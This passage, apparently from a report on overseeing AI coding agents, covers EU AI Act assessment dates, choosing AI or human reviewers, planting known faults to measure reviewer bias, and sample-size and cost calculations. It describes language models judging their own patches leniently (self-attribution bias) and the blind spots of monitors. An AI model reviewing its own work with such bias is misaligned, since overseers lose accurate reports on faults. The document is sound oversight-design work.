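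Biometric systems are the exception within Annex III. Their providers may assess their own systems if they have fully applied the relevant official standards, but otherwise need a notified body. For products under Annex I, the provider follows the assessment procedure in that product's law. If that law lets a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by following official standards, the manufacturer may do so only if it has also followed standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

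The European Commission can extend outside assessment to the other uses in Annex III. In deciding whether to do so, it must consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Articles 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The amendment did not postpone the part of the Act that contains Article 43, and according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), provisions that were not postponed apply from 2 August 2026. Article 43 is therefore formally in force, but the requirements that providers must assess under it start only in 2027 and 2028.

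### Choosing an AI reviewer

A company that uses a language model to check the coding agent has a similar choice between a reviewer that knows more about the task and one that is more independent. The agent that wrote the change has the full history of the task, while another reviewer sees only what the company provides.

| Reviewer | Added cost | Bias it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
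| The same model in the same conversation | One more question | None | Self-attribution bias and the model's blind spots |
| The same model in a fresh context | Reading the change and supporting files again | Self-attribution bias | Blind spots the model has in every conversation, and a taste for its own style |
| A model from another family | A second supplier, separate tests and perhaps sharing code with another company | Some self-preference and some shared blind spots | Faults that both models miss, and the second model's own tastes |
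| A person checking a sample | Staff time for every item | Some faults that AI reviewers share | Faults outside the sample, and automation bias |

A fresh context is the sensible minimum, because it costs little and Khullar and colleagues found that models were better at telling working patches from broken ones in a fresh context. The case for a second model family is less certain. It depends on the two families making different mistakes, which a company can test by counting how many errors the second model catches that the first missed. A fresh copy of the same model would hardly count as a separate reviewer by the accountants' standard.

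Human review of a small random sample catches few of the faults an AI reviewer misses. Suppose an AI reviewer passes 935 changes in a week, four of them faulty, and an engineer spends 15 minutes on each of 50 chosen at random. This takes 12.5 hours, but the sample has only about a 20% chance of containing any of the four faults (1 − (1 − 50/935)⁴). Random samples are more useful for estimating how much the AI reviewer misses over several months. To stop faults this week, the engineer should look at changes on which two AI reviewers disagree, or at those that could do the most damage.

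Whoever selects the AI reviewer also becomes answerable for how well it works. An engineer who persuaded the company to buy a reviewing model may be reluctant to report that it misses a third of the faults, so a different person should check its work.

### Planting known faults

A company can measure its own reviewers' bias instead of assuming that it resembles the bias of bankers or auditors. It plants known faults in otherwise sound changes, gives the same changes to owners and non-owners, and counts how many faults each group catches. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) expects tests of human oversight under the AI Act to range from simple checklists to costly trials of whether oversight works. Planting faults is at the costly end, but it ensures that the company knows the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that nobody may know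 the right answer to many oversight decisions, which is partly why automation bias is hard to prove in court.

Real faults that earlier reviewers missed are good material for the test, since invented ones may be too easy to spot. Reviewers should know that the company plants faults, but not where. A third person should keep the answer key and remove each fault before the change goes live, whatever the verdict. The test also needs changes without faults, because a group could catch every fault by blocking everything.

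Each engineer should review changes from the agent they own and from an agent a colleague owns. The company can then compare each engineer's reviews of the two agents, so the unusual strictness of a few people won't be mistaken for an effect of ownership.

The number of faults needed depends on the size of the difference the company wants to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' catch rates, then for a 5% significance level and 80% power, the number needed in each group is approximately

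n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Power is the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For catch rates of 80% and 70%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 290 faulty items per group. A team that plants 20 faults a week in each group's reviews would need nearly 15 weeks.

Giving both groups the same items can shorten the test, because the number of faults needed then depends on how often the groups disagree. If 15% of the faults are caught only by non-owners and 5% only by owners, about 155 shared faults are enough. If the two groups' misses are unrelated, sharing items does not shorten the test.

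Comparing false alarm rates can require a larger sample. Detecting the difference between blocking 3% and 5% of sound changes takes about 1,500 sound changes per group. These are easier to find, since the company can reuse old changes that have run without trouble for months.

The comparison still mixes bias with knowledge. If owners and outsiders each catch 70% of the faults, the owners' leniency may be cancelling out their better understanding. Giving half of the outsiders the owner's factual notes helps separate the effects of bias and knowledge. If outsiders catch many more faults with the notes than without them, knowledge matters and the company can transfer at least some of it. If outsiders with the notes catch more faults than the owners, bias is a likely explanation, though the outsiders may also have benefited from seeing the change for the first time.

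Reviewers should give each item a probability of being faulty as well as a verdict, so the company can calculate the AUROC. An AI reviewer must be tested on faults in its own work, because the bias disappeared when Khullar and colleagues used another model's patches. The company can collect patches the model wrote that later failed their tests.

### An example with a thousand changes a week

Suppose the coding agent writes 1,000 changes a week, of which 20 (2%) are faulty and 980 are sound. All the figures here are assumptions. The owner catches 70% of the faults, an outsider with good notes catches 80%, and an outsider without context catches 65%. The owner spends 10 minutes on each change, and each outsider spends 15. Each false alarm wastes two hours of someone's time.

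| Each week | Owner | Outsider with context | Outsider without context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults let through | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Sound changes blocked | 29 (3%) | 49 (5%) | 98 (10%) |
| Hours spent reviewing | 167 | 250 | 250 |
| Hours lost to false alarms | 59 | 98 | 196 |
| Total cost if a missed fault costs 20 hours | 350 hours | 430 hours | 590 hours |
| Total cost if a missed fault costs 200 hours | 1,430 hours | 1,150 hours | 1,850 hours |

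The outsider without context is the worst choice no matter how serious a missed fault is. The outsider with context misses two fewer faults than the owner but uses about 122 more hours, so replacing the owner is worthwhile only if catching one more fault is worth more than about 61 hours. That is plausible for a fault in the payment system but not for a misaligned button on the help page.

The owner and the informed outsider are almost equally skilled. If their suspicions follow bell curves of equal width, both have an AUROC of about 0.96, compared with 0.88 for the outsider without context. The owner and the informed outsider therefore differ mostly in strictness. If the owner became strict enough to block 5% of sound changes, they would catch about 78% of the faults and let 4.5 through. The extra false alarms would take 39 hours, or about 26 hours for each additional fault prevented.

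An owner may not be able to become stricter on request, however, if self-justification makes risky changes look safe to them.

The company could also keep the owner as the first reviewer and add an outsider only for the riskiest changes. Suppose half of the faults are in the riskiest 10% of changes, such as those that handle payments or passwords. After the owner's review, 90 of these 100 changes remain, and three of them are faulty. The outsider reads the 90 in about 23 hours and wrongly blocks four or five sound ones, which wastes another 9 hours.

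If the outsider catches half of the three faults, the company spends about 21 hours for each fault prevented, roughly a third of the 61 hours it would spend by replacing the owner everywhere. The estimate depends heavily on how often both reviewers miss the same faults. If the outsider catches only one in five of the faults the owner missed, the figure rises to about 52 hours. The planted-fault test can measure this overlap directly, because it records which faults each reviewer missed.
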